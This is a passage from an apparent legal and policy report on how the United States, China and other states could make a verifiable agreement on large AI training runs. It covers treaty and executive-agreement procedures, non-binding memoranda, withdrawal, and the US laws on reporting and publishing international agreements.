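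But most large training runs produce commercial models, and few people would call a commercial data centre an armament. The chapter's wording also supports the narrower reading. Section 2576, which deals with information for arms control officials, lists programmes on armaments separately from programmes on "technology with potential military application". The second entry would be largely unnecessary if "armaments" already included every technology that an army might use, and courts usually presume that Congress means different things by different words. The narrower reading is therefore the better one for commercial runs, but it is less convincing for a run that the Pentagon orders to train a targeting system. The example agreement covers military runs too, because a military exemption would be an obvious place to hide a banned run.

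Even if every large cluster were an armament, the example agreement would hardly limit it, since it sets no ceiling on training. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range ballistic missiles. The missiles were clearly armaments, but the agreement took effect on signature, without a Senate vote. That agreement also removed a military option, the unannounced launch, just as a ban on undeclared training runs arguably removes the option of secrecy.

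Military significance is harder to judge because the section does not define it. Before Congress added the phrase in 1994, the section covered any obligation to disarm or to reduce or limit forces or armaments. Advance notice would warn China about powerful American models, and the monitoring might reveal something about their purpose, but the armed forces could still train and use those models.

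The 1994 amendment may also have opened a gap for presidents who act alone. The old text covered action under "this chapter or any other law", but the present text refers to "any other Act". A president relying only on Article II could argue that no Act is involved, so the section does not apply. The obvious reply is that this reading would defeat the section's purpose of keeping Congress involved in decisions to limit American arms. A president who ignored that purpose would also be in a weak position under *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), whose best-known opinion holds that presidential power is at its lowest when it conflicts with the will of Congress.

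The example agreement probably falls outside section 2573(b) because it requires notice and monitoring but limits nothing. That could change if negotiators added a ceiling on training, as Scher and colleagues propose. The ceiling would be a limit, and probably a militarily significant one if it applied to the Pentagon. The dispute would then be mostly about the meaning of "armaments", and a cautious administration would ask Congress for approval.

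### Report-and-wait laws

Congress can also authorise agreements in advance while keeping the chance to intervene before they take effect. Under a report-and-wait law, the executive sends Congress the text and waits for a fixed period. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) describes two versions. In one, the agreement takes effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval in time; in the other, only if Congress passes a law approving it. Both usually come with expedited procedures so that a committee cannot hold up the text by not acting on it.

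The disapproval version gives Congress limited power to block an agreement. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions by a vote of one house. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If everyone votes, 34 senators, the same number needed to defeat a treaty, can therefore save an agreement that the rest of Congress opposes.

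Congress has used this model for trade, cross-border access to electronic data, nuclear cooperation and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The CLOUD Act, which covers data access, sets detailed privacy conditions, requires the executive to certify that the other country meets them, and applies the same procedure to revised agreements. A similar law on AI could treat a change in the compute threshold as a revision, so that Congress could review the change without requiring a new treaty.

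One precedent is the nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States and China signed in 1985. Congress approved it that year on condition that the president first certify several things, including assurances about China's nuclear exports. No president did so until January 1998. These conditions kept American nuclear exports to China on hold for 12 years, although Congress had neither rejected the agreement nor held it past a deadline.

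A report-and-wait law does not let Congress control the negotiations. The Justice Department maintains that Congress cannot dictate their time, scope or objectives, and a federal appeals court took a similar view of a law that ordered the State Department to negotiate on sea turtles. With less legal risk, Congress can offer the president a fast vote on an agreement that meets its aims, refuse to fund an agreement, or set an expiry date for the authority to make one.

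### The cost of the two-thirds rule

In *Treaties' End*, Yale law professor Oona Hathaway (2008) argues that the United States should replace the two-thirds vote, for all but a handful of agreements, with a vote of both houses on the finished text. She thinks advance authorisation would not be enough, because Congress would not have approved the actual terms.

She objects partly on democratic grounds. The treaty procedure excludes the House, whose members represent districts of roughly equal population, and gives small states great weight in the Senate. By her calculation, senators representing about 8% of the population could block a treaty. The two-thirds rule also gives the deciding vote to a more extreme senator. When she ranked the senators of 2005–06 from liberal to conservative by their voting records, the 67th was just over twice as conservative as the 51st.

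When Hathaway wrote, the Senate had rejected only 21 treaties in its history, 12 of them despite majority support. Some scholars take the small number as proof that the two-thirds rule does little harm. Hathaway replies that most treaties in trouble never reach a vote. The Senate had 48 treaties waiting in January 2008, including one on trade union rights that had been there since 1949. Presidents may also decide not to negotiate treaties they expect the Senate to reject, and nobody can count those.

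The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and that vote is the clearest warning for an agreement on AI. Many opponents doubted that the United States could detect cheating, even though the treaty had a monitoring system with hundreds of stations. Most methods for checking AI training runs are still being tested, so supporters of an AI agreement sent to the Senate in 2027 would face the same objection with weaker evidence that cheating could be detected.

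Winning a vote of both houses would not be easy either. Hathaway acknowledges that the filibuster lets senators prolong debate until 60 of them vote to end it, so the Senate threshold is only seven votes below the 67 needed for a treaty. The example agreement could also fail in the House, but it needs a House vote on either route, because only legislation can impose the record-keeping duties and pay for the secretariat. A treaty would therefore still need a statute after the Senate approved it, whereas under Hathaway's proposal one statute could approve the agreement and supply the domestic law.

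### Does approval make a commitment last?

A difficult procedure might still be worthwhile if it made agreements more reliable. Nyarko tested whether treaties last longer than executive agreements, using the 7,966 of both types that appeared in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of current agreements, between 1982 and 2012. He treated an agreement's disappearance from the list as its end and applied survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. His models accounted for the president in office, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate.

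Treaties lasted longer in every version of the analysis. For a typical agreement, represented in the model by a defence agreement with Mexico from the Reagan years, a treaty had an estimated 15% chance of ending within the period, compared with 50% for an executive agreement. The list does not show which executive agreements Congress had authorised. Nyarko therefore assumed that the president alone had made the shortest-lived ones, up to 10% of executive agreements, and removed them, but treaties still lasted longer.

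Nyarko's explanation is the familiar one that winning a hard vote signals commitment. If so, the difference should be greatest when the Senate is hostile, and the estimates fit that prediction. At any given time, a treaty's risk of ending was about 27% of an executive agreement's when the president had low support in the Senate, and about 31% when support was higher. He calls this evidence preliminary. The gap between 27% and 31% is small, and no president in those years could win approval for a treaty without votes from the other party.

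The main weakness of Nyarko's study is that agreements can disappear from the list because they have served their purpose. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko did not control for how long the parties had meant each agreement to last. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States made four successive food-aid agreements with Taiwan. Each expiry would look like a failure in Nyarko's data, although the cooperation continued and the governments were only updating quantities and terms. Koremenos examined 76 agreements involving the United States from a random sample of international agreements. The executive agreements were much more likely than the treaties to have a fixed term and to deal with subjects where conditions were hard to predict.

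Nyarko's result therefore shows that the two forms last for different lengths of time, but not that a Senate vote would make a given agreement last longer. Presidents may also choose the treaty form for promises they already expect to keep. The defence figures need particular caution because the data include so few defence treaties that the 15% estimate depends heavily on how treaties fared in other fields.

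Koremenos would recommend a fixed term for an agreement on frontier AI, since better training methods would make any compute threshold less effective every year. A series of short agreements, each with a new threshold, might keep the two countries cooperating for longer than a permanent one that both had stopped taking seriously. But each renewal would also give them a chance to leave, so the choice depends on whether they fear an outdated agreement more than a lapsed one.

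### When presidents leave

The Constitution contains no procedure for leaving a treaty, as Hessel (2016) observes in the *Yale Law Journal*, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice without asking the Senate, and the treaty ended for the United States in June 2002. House members sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case without deciding whether Bush had the power to withdraw alone. The Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988. Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned.

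These cases show that even an overwhelming vote does not oblige a later president to stay in a treaty. They do not refute Nyarko's findings, since both treaties lasted about 30 years and survived several changes of party in the White House. His data also stop in 2012, before the INF Treaty ended.

In January 2026 the administration announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*. The list included the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Withdrawal from that convention takes effect a year after formal notice. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the mainstream legal view is that a president may leave a Senate-approved treaty when international law permits it, at least if Congress and the Senate have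 not restricted withdrawal.

Whether Congress can restrict the president's power to withdraw from treaties is disputed. In late 2023 Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without either a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) recounts that Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, two American law professors, had argued about an earlier bill that such a ban would make the president's authority "much less certain." The executive branch is unlikely to accept that Congress can impose such limits. In 2020 the first Trump administration left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over military sites, without giving the advance notice Congress had required. According to Lawfare, the Justice Department said that the waiting period interfered with the president's exclusive power to execute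 treaties and conduct diplomacy.

Hathaway thinks agreements approved by statute can be harder for a president to leave, because one person cannot repeal an act of Congress. The Justice Department disagrees here too. Lawfare reports that the department claimed the same power to withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement, which both houses had approved by statute. A president may be able to end the international commitment but not repeal the domestic law that carries it out. If Congress wrote the record-keeping duties into a statute that did not depend on the agreement, American laboratories would still have to keep their records after a withdrawal, but China would lose its right to see them.

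China's negotiators would have good reason to ask for both a statute of this kind and a long notice period. An American president claims the power to withdraw from an agreement without Congress, while Chinese law requires the legislature to approve leaving an agreement as well as joining it. A six-month notice period, as in the ABM and INF treaties, would keep the inspectors in place for those six months.

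## Non-binding agreements between governments

Constitutions generally require a parliamentary vote only on binding agreements. A government can usually avoid the vote by making clear that an agreement's written terms create no legal obligation. The understandings on AI that the United States and China reached in 2026 all took this form or a looser one.

### How lawyers tell them from treaties

The UN's International Law Commission is preparing guidance on non-binding agreements. Rolf Einar Fife, the chair of its drafting committee, explained in *Non-legally binding international agreements* (2026) that the draft covers written agreements between states or international organisations that do not in themselves create rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The draft calls those who make them "participants" because "parties" is a term from treaty law.

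Whether an agreement is binding depends on whether the participants shared an intention to be legally bound. Under the draft, a lawyer first looks for an express statement on this point. A clause saying that the agreement is not binding is "normally sufficient", but other provisions may contradict it, for example by setting up a way to settle disputes. If the text has no such clause, the lawyer weighs all the evidence, including the circumstances in which the governments adopted the text and how they behaved afterwards. The agreement's title does not settle the question. The committee left the detailed list of indicators for a later session.

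Some lawyers prefer a more objective test, which gives less weight to what the signatories say they meant. In 1994 the International Court of Justice considered minutes that the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain had signed. Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make a binding agreement. The Court held that the minutes were binding anyway, because they listed commitments the two governments had accepted.

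Drafters signal whether they intend an agreement to be binding mainly through verbs. "Shall" and "agree" suggest a treaty, while "intend to" suggests a non-binding text. British officials use "will" in non-binding texts, but the US State Department advises against it. In practice, these verbs are poor evidence of intent. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) examined more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements made by US agencies and found "shall" in 45% of them, and in 31% of those that expressly disclaimed legal force.

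Registration is another clue to whether a text is binding. The UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN, but one government can register a text without the other's agreement, and an unregistered treaty still binds. When the International Court of Justice treated the memorandum between Somalia and Kenya as binding, it noted that the text had a clause on entry into force and that Somalia had waited almost five years to protest against Kenya's registration. Governments' conduct can also be evidence that a text is not binding. In 2025 the Court held that a document Gabon presented as a 1974 convention with Equatorial Guinea had no legal force, partly because the two governments had behaved for decades as if it did not exist.

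Governments sometimes disagree about whether an agreement between them is binding. According to Bradley and colleagues, the United States regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as non-binding, while Iran insisted that it was binding. In the 1990s the United States considered certain defence memoranda binding, but Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom did not.

### Why governments choose them

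When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the Iran deal was not a treaty, he replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". The Obama administration's emissions target under the Paris climate agreement was also not binding. The clause on targets says that developed countries "should" cut emissions, where "shall" would have made the cuts an obligation. To act on both promises, the administration used powers that Congress had already granted to waive sanctions on Iran and issue new climate regulations.

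Governments also have reasons besides avoiding a vote to choose non-binding agreements. Officials told Bradley and colleagues that these agreements are quicker to make, easier to leave, and suited to an agency unsure of its future funding. Regulators in Canada, Australia and India often cannot sign anything binding without going to a higher level of government. An antitrust official at the US Justice Department called non-binding agreements "trust-building exercises" and said the department tended to use them with China, India and Russia.

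Non-binding promises are usually less credible than binding ones. President George W. Bush first offered Russia a non-binding agreement on reducing nuclear weapons, but Vladimir Putin insisted on a binding one, partly to make sure the United States was committed. Some agencies also require a binding text for practical reasons. The Federal Aviation Administration uses one whenever an agreement involves transferring money or staff, because it wants to be able to recover its costs and needs binding waivers of liability.

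In the data that Bradley and colleagues collected, the number of formal non-binding agreements rose gradually from 1989 and faster from the late 2000s. Over roughly the same period, binding executive agreements fell from an average of 257 a year under President Clinton to 148 under President Obama. Older records are harder to find, so the data exaggerate the growth in non-binding agreements. The data also greatly understate the totals, because the Defense Department handed over only several hundred of the more than 6,000 non-binding agreements it had identified. Nearly all the officials interviewed said that their agencies were using non-binding agreements more.

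The trend extends beyond the United States. The researchers surveyed officials and scholars in more than a dozen countries, and most reported an increase. A Mexican respondent said that 70% of the agreements submitted to the foreign ministry for review were now non-binding. The Dutch respondent was the exception, having seen no increase. In most of the countries, the legislature had little involvement. About 50 delegations discussed the subject at the UN in October 2024. *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025) reports that many of them stressed that these agreements were growing in number and needed to stay flexible.

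### Rwanda and Turkey

In April 2022 the United Kingdom and Rwanda signed a memorandum under which Britain could send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which would then decide their claims. The government published the text, but because the memorandum was expressly non-binding, the 2010 Act did not require ministers to lay it before Parliament. The Lords committee on international agreements objected that the government had used the royal prerogative to make, without parliamentary scrutiny, an arrangement with serious consequences for human rights.

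In November 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that removals to Rwanda would be unlawful because there was a real risk that Rwanda would return refugees to countries where they faced persecution. The government responded with a treaty, signed that December, in which Rwanda promised not to send the people it received anywhere except back to Britain. Because this promise was binding, the treaty had to go before Parliament. The Lords voted in January 2024 to delay ratification until the safeguards were in place, but ministers ratified the treaty in April.

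By the time the treaty reached Parliament, Britain had already paid Rwanda about £240 million. Replacing the memorandum with a treaty let members examine the policy, but 20 months late and without giving the Lords a veto. The treaty also gave Rwanda legal rights that the memorandum had not, including a basis for claiming payment. After a new British government cancelled the scheme in July 2024, Rwanda began arbitration over payments that it said the treaty still required.

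The EU-Turkey statement of 18 March 2016 avoided parliamentary approval by taking the form of a press release from the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. Under the statement, Turkey would take back migrants who crossed to the Greek islands, and for each Syrian returned, the EU would resettle another from Turkey. The EU also promised up to €3 billion on top of €3 billion already pledged. A treaty with Turkey on these terms would probably have needed the European Parliament's consent, because asylum is a field of ordinary EU legislation.

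Three asylum seekers challenged the EU-Turkey statement in the EU's General Court. The European Council replied that it had made no agreement. The leaders had met Turkey's prime minister as representatives of their own countries, it said, and the term "EU" in the press release was a simplification for the general public. In February 2017 the court accepted that this was not an act of any EU institution, so it had no jurisdiction to review the statement. An appeal failed in 2018 on procedural grounds.

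The General Court therefore never decided whether the statement was binding. If it was, the member states had made the agreement, so their constitutions determined whether their parliaments should have voted on it. None of the governments treated it as binding. An agreement on AI could raise the same difficulty if leaders announced it at a summit without saying whether they were acting for their states, for an organisation or only for themselves as politicians.

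### What governments have agreed on AI

The *Pax Silica Declaration* has the fullest text of the recent arrangements between governments, apart from the Paris Call, which companies also signed. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with partners including Japan and South Korea to secure the supply chain for AI. The text on the Lithuanian government's website is less than two pages long. It covers frontier models, computing power, chips, minerals and energy, but its participants mostly "recognize", "believe", "seek" and "intend". They come closest to a promise when they say they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology. The declaration has no clause on its legal status, but its wording leaves little doubt that it is non-binding. It has no rule on training runs and no means of verification. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's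 foreign ministry has published, uses similar language.

The United States and China have published no joint text on AI. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI, but the United States had made no similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared. After a summit in Washington in September, each government issued its own account, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In its fact sheet, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the president's preferred name for AI, and a communication channel for SI incidents. The Chinese State Council called them an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the State Council said "in November 2026".

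These differences are small, but neither text explains what counts as an incident, who must report it or how quickly. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) said a one-page Chinese statement gave few details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that later talks could cover responses to AI agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

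When Presidents Obama and Xi reached an understanding on cybersecurity in 2015, their governments announced it in the same way. The White House described it in a fact sheet and China in a summary of the visit. Bradley and colleagues think a formal non-binding agreement probably lay behind the announcements, but it was still undisclosed in 2023. Outsiders cannot tell whether the incident channel also rests on an unpublished text.

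There is even less in writing about the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's account referred more generally to keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved*.

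In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions, but the only source a legislator could examine is a television interview. It also falls outside the International Law Commission's draft, which deals only with written agreements.

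### Should important ones need approval?

The argument for requiring a vote on non-binding agreements is that some are very similar to binding ones, so if a government can choose the form freely, it can also choose whether its legislature has a say. In 2013, for example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission signed a binding agreement to exchange safety information with Vietnam and a very similar non-binding one with Australia. Melo Araujo, Petetin and colleagues (2025), in *House of Lords International Agreements Committee inquiry on Review of treaty scrutiny*, urged Britain to give Parliament full power to approve treaties and to extend scrutiny to non-binding instruments.

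The consequences of a non-binding agreement can be hard to undo, even though the next government is legally free to drop it. This weakens the argument that a legislature has less to fear from such agreements. The United States promised the Taliban in 2020 that its forces would leave Afghanistan, and President Biden later said that missing the deadline would probably have led to attacks on American troops. Similarly, Parliament could not recover the money that Britain had already paid to Rwanda.

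A second difficulty is the number of agreements. The Swiss government, responding to complaints from a parliamentary committee, promised to consult parliament more often but said that involving it in every non-binding instrument would be unfeasible. An approval rule would therefore have to apply only to important agreements. In 2021 the Lords committee proposed that ministers should report agreements that are politically or economically important, impose material obligations on residents, affect human rights, relate directly to a treaty or involve significant spending. These criteria are sensible, but ministers would normally be the first to judge whether an agreement meets them.

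The most serious objection to wider duties to report and publish non-binding agreements is that governments would stop writing them down. Bradley and colleagues, who proposed such duties, considered the risk that officials might turn to telephone calls or to notes that they never exchange, which would weaken cooperation without making it more open. They thought this unlikely to be a big problem, because agencies need a common text that their staff and successors can consult. They also found that agencies often failed to disclose agreements simply because no procedure existed for doing so.

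Their reassurance is less convincing for a compulsory vote. A vote can defeat an agreement, whereas a duty to report one mostly creates paperwork, so governments have more reason to avoid a vote. The evidence behind the reassurance also comes mainly from agencies that manage routine business. Presidents bargaining at a summit may be content with a spoken understanding, as the Shenzhen meeting suggests. An agreement that needs inspectors would need a written text, because people at hundreds of sites would have to know what they may open and count.

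Congress could avoid much of this problem by controlling the powers that a president needs to carry out an agreement. Bradley and colleagues suggest that it could narrow those powers, or bar a president from using them to implement a non-binding agreement without new approval. It did something similar in 2015, when it suspended the president's power to waive sanctions on Iran while it reviewed the nuclear deal. Majorities in both houses opposed the deal but could not stop it under the review law, so this approach works best when the law requires a vote in favour. It also applies to spoken agreements, since a president needs the same legal powers to carry them out.

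### The example agreement as a memorandum

The United States and China could instead put the terms of the example agreement in a memorandum. Each government would state that it "intends to" declare training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a final clause would specify that the memorandum creates no legal obligations. The president would not need the Senate's consent. Section 2573(b) of Title 22, on obligations to limit armaments, would not apply, because the memorandum would not oblige the United States to do anything. In China, the memorandum would probably not need to go to the Standing Committee. If Britain and Germany joined, neither would have to put the text through its treaty procedure.

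The memorandum would still depend on domestic law. In the United States the division would be roughly as follows:

| Term | What the president could offer | What would probably need Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring large runs | Notice of federal runs and of any that companies volunteer | A lasting duty on all companies to report |
| No undeclared runs | A promise about federal agencies | A ban on undeclared private runs |
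| Tamper-evident records | A request to companies | A duty to keep them |
| Technical secretariat | Officials for a joint working group | Its own budget, legal immunity for its staff, and entry to private sites without the owner's consent |
| Response to a significant breach | A statement of when cooperation would stop | Nothing |

A version based only on the middle column would leave out any company that refused to take part, and most large runs are commercial. The president would still need Congress to pass a law for the memorandum to work as designed. The Chinese government can impose record-keeping by regulation and might be able to carry out most of its side without a vote in the legislature, so the American side would be less certain.

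The form of the agreement would also affect how a state could leave it. Under a memorandum, a state with 100,000 chips could suddenly stop cooperating and finish a secret training run at the threshold within a month. This would break no legal duty, even if the memorandum mentioned six months' notice, but it would breach a treaty with the same notice period. The other state could stop cooperating in either case, so the practical difference is smaller than the legal one. Still, a treaty would make a sudden exit harder to present as acceptable, and it would give officials who wanted to stay a stronger argument within their own government.

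Bradley and colleagues observe that non-binding agreements work well when each side can stop as soon as the other does and neither has much to lose. A one-year exchange of chip registers, released a region at a time, would nearly meet this condition, as would a few reciprocal visits. About a fifth of the formal agreements in their data mention inspections, so it would not be unusual for a memorandum to cover them. Permanent monitoring is less suitable because it requires large investments and because neither state could take back what the other had learned about the location of its chips or the layout of its data centres.

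Careless drafting could also create a binding treaty by accident. The example agreement has a joint secretariat and agreed consequences for a "significant breach", which both look like features of a treaty. If the negotiators left out the clause on legal status, one government might later argue that the text was binding. If that government was right, the other would have taken on a treaty obligation that its legislature had never approved.

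A vote on the memorandum would add little where Congress already had to pass a law to carry it out, because members could attach conditions to that law. For example, the law could let the government collect records from laboratories but not share them with another country until both houses had approved the arrangement by joint resolution. But the president might still tell Beijing about military training runs, which the Pentagon knows about without any new law, and Congress might learn of it only if someone had a duty to report it.

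## Duties to report and publish agreements

A legislature that does not vote on an agreement may still have a right to read it. A reporting duty requires the executive to give the legislature the text, whether or not the public sees it, while a publication duty requires the executive to make the text public. Neither duty lets anyone block an agreement. Legislators who read a classified text can respond by changing a law or refusing money, but journalists, companies and voters need a text they can discuss openly. How well a government complies with either duty depends partly on the penalty for ignoring it.

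### Registration with the United Nations

The harshest penalty for failing to register a treaty was in Article 18 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, which took effect in 1920, when many people blamed secret alliances for the First World War. Members had to register every new treaty with the League's secretariat, which then published it. A treaty was not supposed to bind anyone until it was registered. A state that regretted a promise could therefore argue that an unregistered treaty had never bound it. If that argument succeeded, the state that had relied on the promise would lose its rights. Lawyers disagreed about whether Article 18 had this effect.

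Article 102 of the UN Charter (1945) kept the duty to register treaties but reduced the penalty for breaching it. An unregistered treaty is binding, but its parties cannot invoke it before a UN organ such as the Security Council or the International Court of Justice. Qatar waited about six months to register minutes it had signed with Bahrain, and did so shortly before suing. The Court held in 1994 that late registration did not affect the minutes' validity. A government can therefore keep a treaty out of the UN's records for years and still avoid the penalty by registering it when it wants to go to court.

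The United States and China would lose little by leaving the example agreement unregistered. Neither accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, each has a veto in the Security Council, and they would take most disputes to their own technical secretariat, which is not a UN organ. The penalty for not registering would matter only if the agreement gave the Court jurisdiction. Either government could register the text alone, so keeping it secret would require both to cooperate. China's 1990 statute on treaty-making requires the foreign ministry to register treaties with the UN and provides for the Standing Committee's gazette to publish those the committee has approved. Article 102 does not cover non-binding instruments, so a memorandum would not need to be registered.

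### Publication as a condition of domestic effect

Some constitutions deny a treaty some domestic legal effects until the government publishes it. Under Article 55 of the French constitution, a properly ratified or approved treaty overrides ordinary statutes, but only once it has been published and only if the other party applies it too. French courts will not enforce an unpublished treaty against a private person. Under Article 93 of the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions meant to bind everyone do so only after they are published.

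If France joined the example agreement but did not publish it, it could not use the agreement to make a French laboratory keep records. France would still owe those records to the other parties under international law, so withholding the text could put it in breach. The government therefore has a strong reason to publish any duty that falls on companies, but this reason does not apply to terms that governments can carry out by themselves, such as a private understanding about which data centres the inspectors will visit first.

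### The undisclosed commitments behind the American law

The United States relies mainly on a reporting statute, the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972. According to *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, a Senate subcommittee began investigating American commitments abroad in 1969 and discovered agreements on bases and military aid that presidents had made without Congress's knowledge. These included one with Ethiopia in 1960, one with Laos in 1963 and secret annexes to a 1953 agreement on bases in Spain.

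Senator Clifford Case introduced the bill in response. It required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of every binding international agreement other than a treaty within 60 days after it took effect. The United States would already be committed by then, but Congress would know about the agreement. The duty covered most US international agreements, because few of them were treaties.

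The executive branch often missed the 60-day deadline. From 1978 the president had to explain late reports to Congress every year, and for five fiscal years between 1988 and 2007 Congress also prohibited spending federal money on any agreement it had not received on time. A similar rule would hurt an agreement on AI, which needs money for inspectors and a secretariat, but the current Act does not contain one.

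A separate statute governed publication and had wide exceptions. A 1994 amendment let the State Department leave an agreement unpublished if it thought the public had too little interest in it. In October 2020 the United States reportedly signed an agreement with Sudan on claims from the 1998 bombings of two American embassies, which apparently committed the United States to pass a law restoring Sudan's immunity from lawsuits. Just Security pointed out that the public had no access to the text and that the executive did not have to show Congress such an agreement until it was binding.

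### What the Act requires now

Congress rewrote the Act in December 2022, and the changes took effect in September 2023. The current text is in the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*. Every month the Secretary of State must send Congress the texts of all international agreements that the United States signed or otherwise finalised in the previous month. The texts go to the leaders of both parties in both houses and to the two foreign affairs committees. The Secretary must report each agreement again in the month after it takes effect, but has to resend the text only if it has changed. The definition of an international agreement now includes treaties that need the Senate's two-thirds vote.

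The executive must explain in each report what legal authority it relied on and whether carrying out the agreement will require new laws or regulations. The Congressional Research Service points out that the earlier deadline gives Congress time to support, oppose or restrict an agreement before it binds the United States.

The Act defines "text" broadly to prevent officials from sending Congress a main agreement without the documents that qualify it. The definition includes any annex, side agreement or side letter made "contemporaneously and in conjunction with" the main text, even if the parties did not sign both on the same day. The chair or ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of either foreign affairs committee can ask for a copy of an implementing agreement made later, and the secretary has 30 days to supply it. This rule does not cover some implementing agreements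 of the Defense Department and intelligence agencies.

The State Department must also publish the text of a binding agreement on its website within 120 days after it takes effect. There are five exemptions:

| Exempt from publication | What it might cover in an agreement on AI |
|---|---|
| Texts containing classified information, or information that other US laws protect from disclosure | Locations of sensitive data centres, details of chips, trade secrets |
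| Texts on military operations, exercises, logistics, personnel exchanges and similar matters | Rules for using AI in a joint military exercise |
| Terms of grants and similar aid paid from foreign assistance funds | American aid to help a third country set up a chip register |
| Technical details of a specific project under an agreement already published | The format of inspectors' reports |
| Texts that a depositary or similar body has published | A treaty with many parties that the UN has already put online |

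The first exemption is the most important for an agreement on AI. The State Department's *Publication, Coordination, and Reporting of International Agreements* (2023), the regulations that implement the Act, interprets it to include anything exempt under the Freedom of Information Act, which protects confidential business information as well as national secrets. The exemption applies to any agreement that "contains" protected information, and the definition of "text" includes annexes. Read literally, these rules could let a single classified annex on the layout of data centres keep the whole agreement off the website.

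It is unclear under the Act whether the department would have to publish the rest. But the Act expressly does not authorise withholding information that another law requires to be disclosed, so a journalist could still request the unclassified parts under the Freedom of Information Act. Negotiators could avoid the dispute by including a clause in which both governments promise to publish the main text.

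### Which non-binding instruments count

Before 2022 Congress had no general right to see non-binding instruments. Members who asked for one sometimes met a refusal even after it had been signed with a foreign government, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Enhancing Transparency on International Agreements and Non-Binding Instruments* (2022). The amended Act covers "qualifying non-binding instruments", which have to pass a test with two parts:

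1. The United States makes or carries out the instrument with a foreign government, an international organisation or another foreign entity.
2. Either the instrument "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy, or the chair or ranking member of a foreign affairs committee has written to the Secretary of State about it.

A foreign entity does not have to be a government, so a memorandum with a Chinese AI company could qualify, but a memorandum with an American company could not, however much it affected AI development.

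To judge whether an instrument is significant, officials consider whether it matters to relations with another country, affects the rights or duties of people in the United States or the laws of individual US states, or has budgetary effects. They also consider whether it requires changes to US law, creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, or interests Congress or the public. The original regulations included a phrase stating that no single factor was decisive. The State Department deleted it in December 2023 because readers might have concluded that an instrument needed to meet several factors to be significant.

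The written request is useful when officials decide that an instrument is not significant. In April 2025 the ranking member of the Senate committee used it to ask for the American arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States. The State Department included the diplomatic notes in its report for the following month. The Senate committee had refused to require members to name a document in these requests, because they would struggle to name one they had never seen.

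The department has already treated one text on AI, a multilateral Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, as a qualifying instrument. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department cited only the president's constitutional power to conduct diplomacy for this and every other qualifying instrument in its published statements through July 2026.

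Under the regulations, officials also usually need not submit a document recording the general outcomes of a meeting between senior officials if they make it public within 30 days. This exemption would probably cover the White House fact sheet on the AI dialogue with China, but not an unpublished text with details of the incident channel.

### Defence, intelligence and spoken understandings

The largest exclusion concerns the Defense Department, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. A non-binding instrument does not qualify if it is signed, put into operation or implemented under the authorities these bodies rely on, even if a committee chair requests it. The Senate committee accepted the exclusion because it understood that the reform could not otherwise become law, and it encouraged the armed services and intelligence committees to do the oversight instead. The Cato Institute's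 *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* quotes Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, who call this "a major gap in the new oversight regime". The State Department must still report the Pentagon's binding agreements.

The word "implements" might make the gap larger than it appears. Intelligence agencies would probably help check China's declarations by looking for hidden data centres and smuggled chips. A reluctant administration could argue that the agencies were therefore implementing the memorandum, so the whole text fell outside the Act, even if diplomats had negotiated and signed it. But this reading would exclude any important arrangement in which an intelligence agency had some part. The department's treatment of the understanding on military AI also suggests that it does not exclude a text merely because the subject is military.

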